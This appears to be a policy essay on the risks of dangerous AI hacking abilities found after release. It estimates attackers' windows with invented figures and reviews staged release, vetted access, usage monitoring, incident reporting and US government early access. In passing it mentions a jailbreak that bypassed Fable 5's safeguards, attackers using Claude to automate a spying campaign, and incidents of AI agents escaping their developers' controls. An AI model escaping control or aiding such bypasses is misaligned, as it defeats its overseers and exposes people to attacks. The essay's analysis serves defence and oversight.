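The June withdrawal is also an argument for open weights. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their networks lost it for two weeks, whereas nobody can take away a model that runs on an organisation's own computers. This permanence helps defenders as well as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI.

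### When late discovery does damage

An ability that comes to light after release does harm if attackers can use it before anyone stops them. To see how long they have, count the days from the model's release. Let a be the day attackers start using the ability and d the day the developer or defenders notice it. Let w be the number of days it then takes to withdraw the model, and f the number it takes to fix the systems at risk. The attackers' window lasts

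d + min(w, f) − a

days, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. If the result is zero or less, the discovery came after release but still in time. With open weights there is no withdrawal, so the window lasts until defenders have fixed their systems.

Late discovery is therefore most dangerous when attackers find the ability first, monitoring is weak, withdrawal is slow or impossible, defenders need a long time to respond, and each successful attack does a lot of harm.

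Suppose that attackers make 20 attempts a day, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Over 30 days they make 600 attempts and cause an expected loss of

600 × 0.01 × $1 million = $6 million.

Society can absorb a loss of that size, and a developer might even be able to pay for it. If a single success would be catastrophic, what matters is the chance of at least one. Even if only 0.1% of attempts succeed, 600 attempts give a chance of

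1 − 0.999^600 = 45%.

The table uses the same invented figures and assumes that attackers start on day 10 and that fixing the vulnerable systems takes 90 days.

| Situation | Day someone notices | Attackers' window | Loss at 1% success | Chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, good monitoring, one day to withdraw | 12 | 3 days | $0.6 million | 6% |
| Hosted model, weak monitoring, one day to withdraw | 39 | 30 days | $6 million | 45% |
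| Open weights | 12 | 92 days | $18.4 million | 84% |

The first two rows have the same withdrawal time, so their results differ only because of how long the attack goes unnoticed. An emergency shutdown like the one in June is useful only if someone realises it is needed. Even in the first row, the chance is uncomfortably high for a catastrophic harm. To keep it below 1%, the developer would have to end the attacks within about 12 hours of the first attempt.

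Real attackers would not make the same number of attempts every day, since they might give up or share a method that works. Open models can also make attempts much cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long attempt at a simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far on average, but an attacker who can make about 70 times as many attempts for the same money can tolerate a much lower success rate.

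The 90 days for repairs is also a guess, but good evidence shows that defenders can be slower than attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the "patch gap", the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before it sends the update to users. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from those fixes and built working exploits for six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attack could read files on a user's computer if the user simply opened a web page.

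The defenders here had found the flaw and written the fix, but publishing the fix gave attackers what they needed. Mozilla can at least send an update to all Firefox users. Many organisations have old systems that are hard to update. One critic of open release told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Switching to new cryptography, as Anthropic and OpenAI are now doing, also takes months.

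### How well the remedies have worked

Staged release gives a model to a few users before everyone else. It has worked best so far in the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which let selected defenders look for vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. In the formula's terms, defenders began repairs before day a. The number of vulnerabilities found overstates the benefit, though, because a flaw remains dangerous until users install a fix.

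Staging has a weaker record as a way to find problems. At the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the government had cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the delay but no fault found during it. Anthropic also staged the release of Fable 5 in a sense, by giving the public only the version with more safeguards, and still had to withdraw both versions.

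Vetted access depends on knowing who the users are. Anthropic was able to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations four days before the government lifted the remaining controls. With Fable 5, it had no way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut out everyone. A developer that had verified its users in advance could have withdrawn the model from some of them and kept it available to the rest, though verification would have reduced their privacy.

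Someone also has to choose who gets access. Anthropic and OpenAI originally did this themselves. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government had begun to make these choices, although a White House official denied that it approves releases. The Center for American Progress warned that a government acting in secret could give early access to its political allies and deny it to their opponents.

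Usage monitoring has caught serious misuse, but not always early. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on AI and hacking, describes a spying campaign in which attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in late 2025.

For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop jailbreaks. If a researcher discovers a new jailbreak 60 days after release, the company can search only the most recent 30 days of data for earlier uses, unless it has kept suspicious conversations for longer. Researchers outside the company, at Amazon, revealed the bypass in June.

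Incident reporting was fast but badly organised. According to the Miami Herald, Amazon told the government before it told Anthropic, the only company that could fix the problem. Anthropic says the government then gave it only verbal evidence. The two sides also had no shared scale for judging how serious the bypass was. The draft severity scale might provide one next time.

These are failures of a voluntary system. After several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' controls, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice already requires its signatories to look for problems after release, but the United States had no equivalent system in June.

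### Early access for the government

A week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order meant to give the US government an earlier look at such models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

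Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the text of the order, the government gets access before those partners do, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The government would also help choose the partners. A separate clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, which could shorten the time defenders need.

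The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

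Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so it did not exist when Anthropic released Fable 5. The government reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's analysis, noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

Early access would help most with a dangerous hacking ability that the developer had missed or played down. It might not have changed the outcome in June, because the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had also notified officials of the planned release several times, and that the officials had not objected. The order's test covers only hacking, so it would not reveal biological or unlisted abilities.

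The framework also reportedly leaves out open models, for which testing before release matters most. Chinese developers would have little reason to volunteer in any case. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. On 17 September, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, which it found to be the highest of any open model yet. By then the model had been available for at least two weeks.
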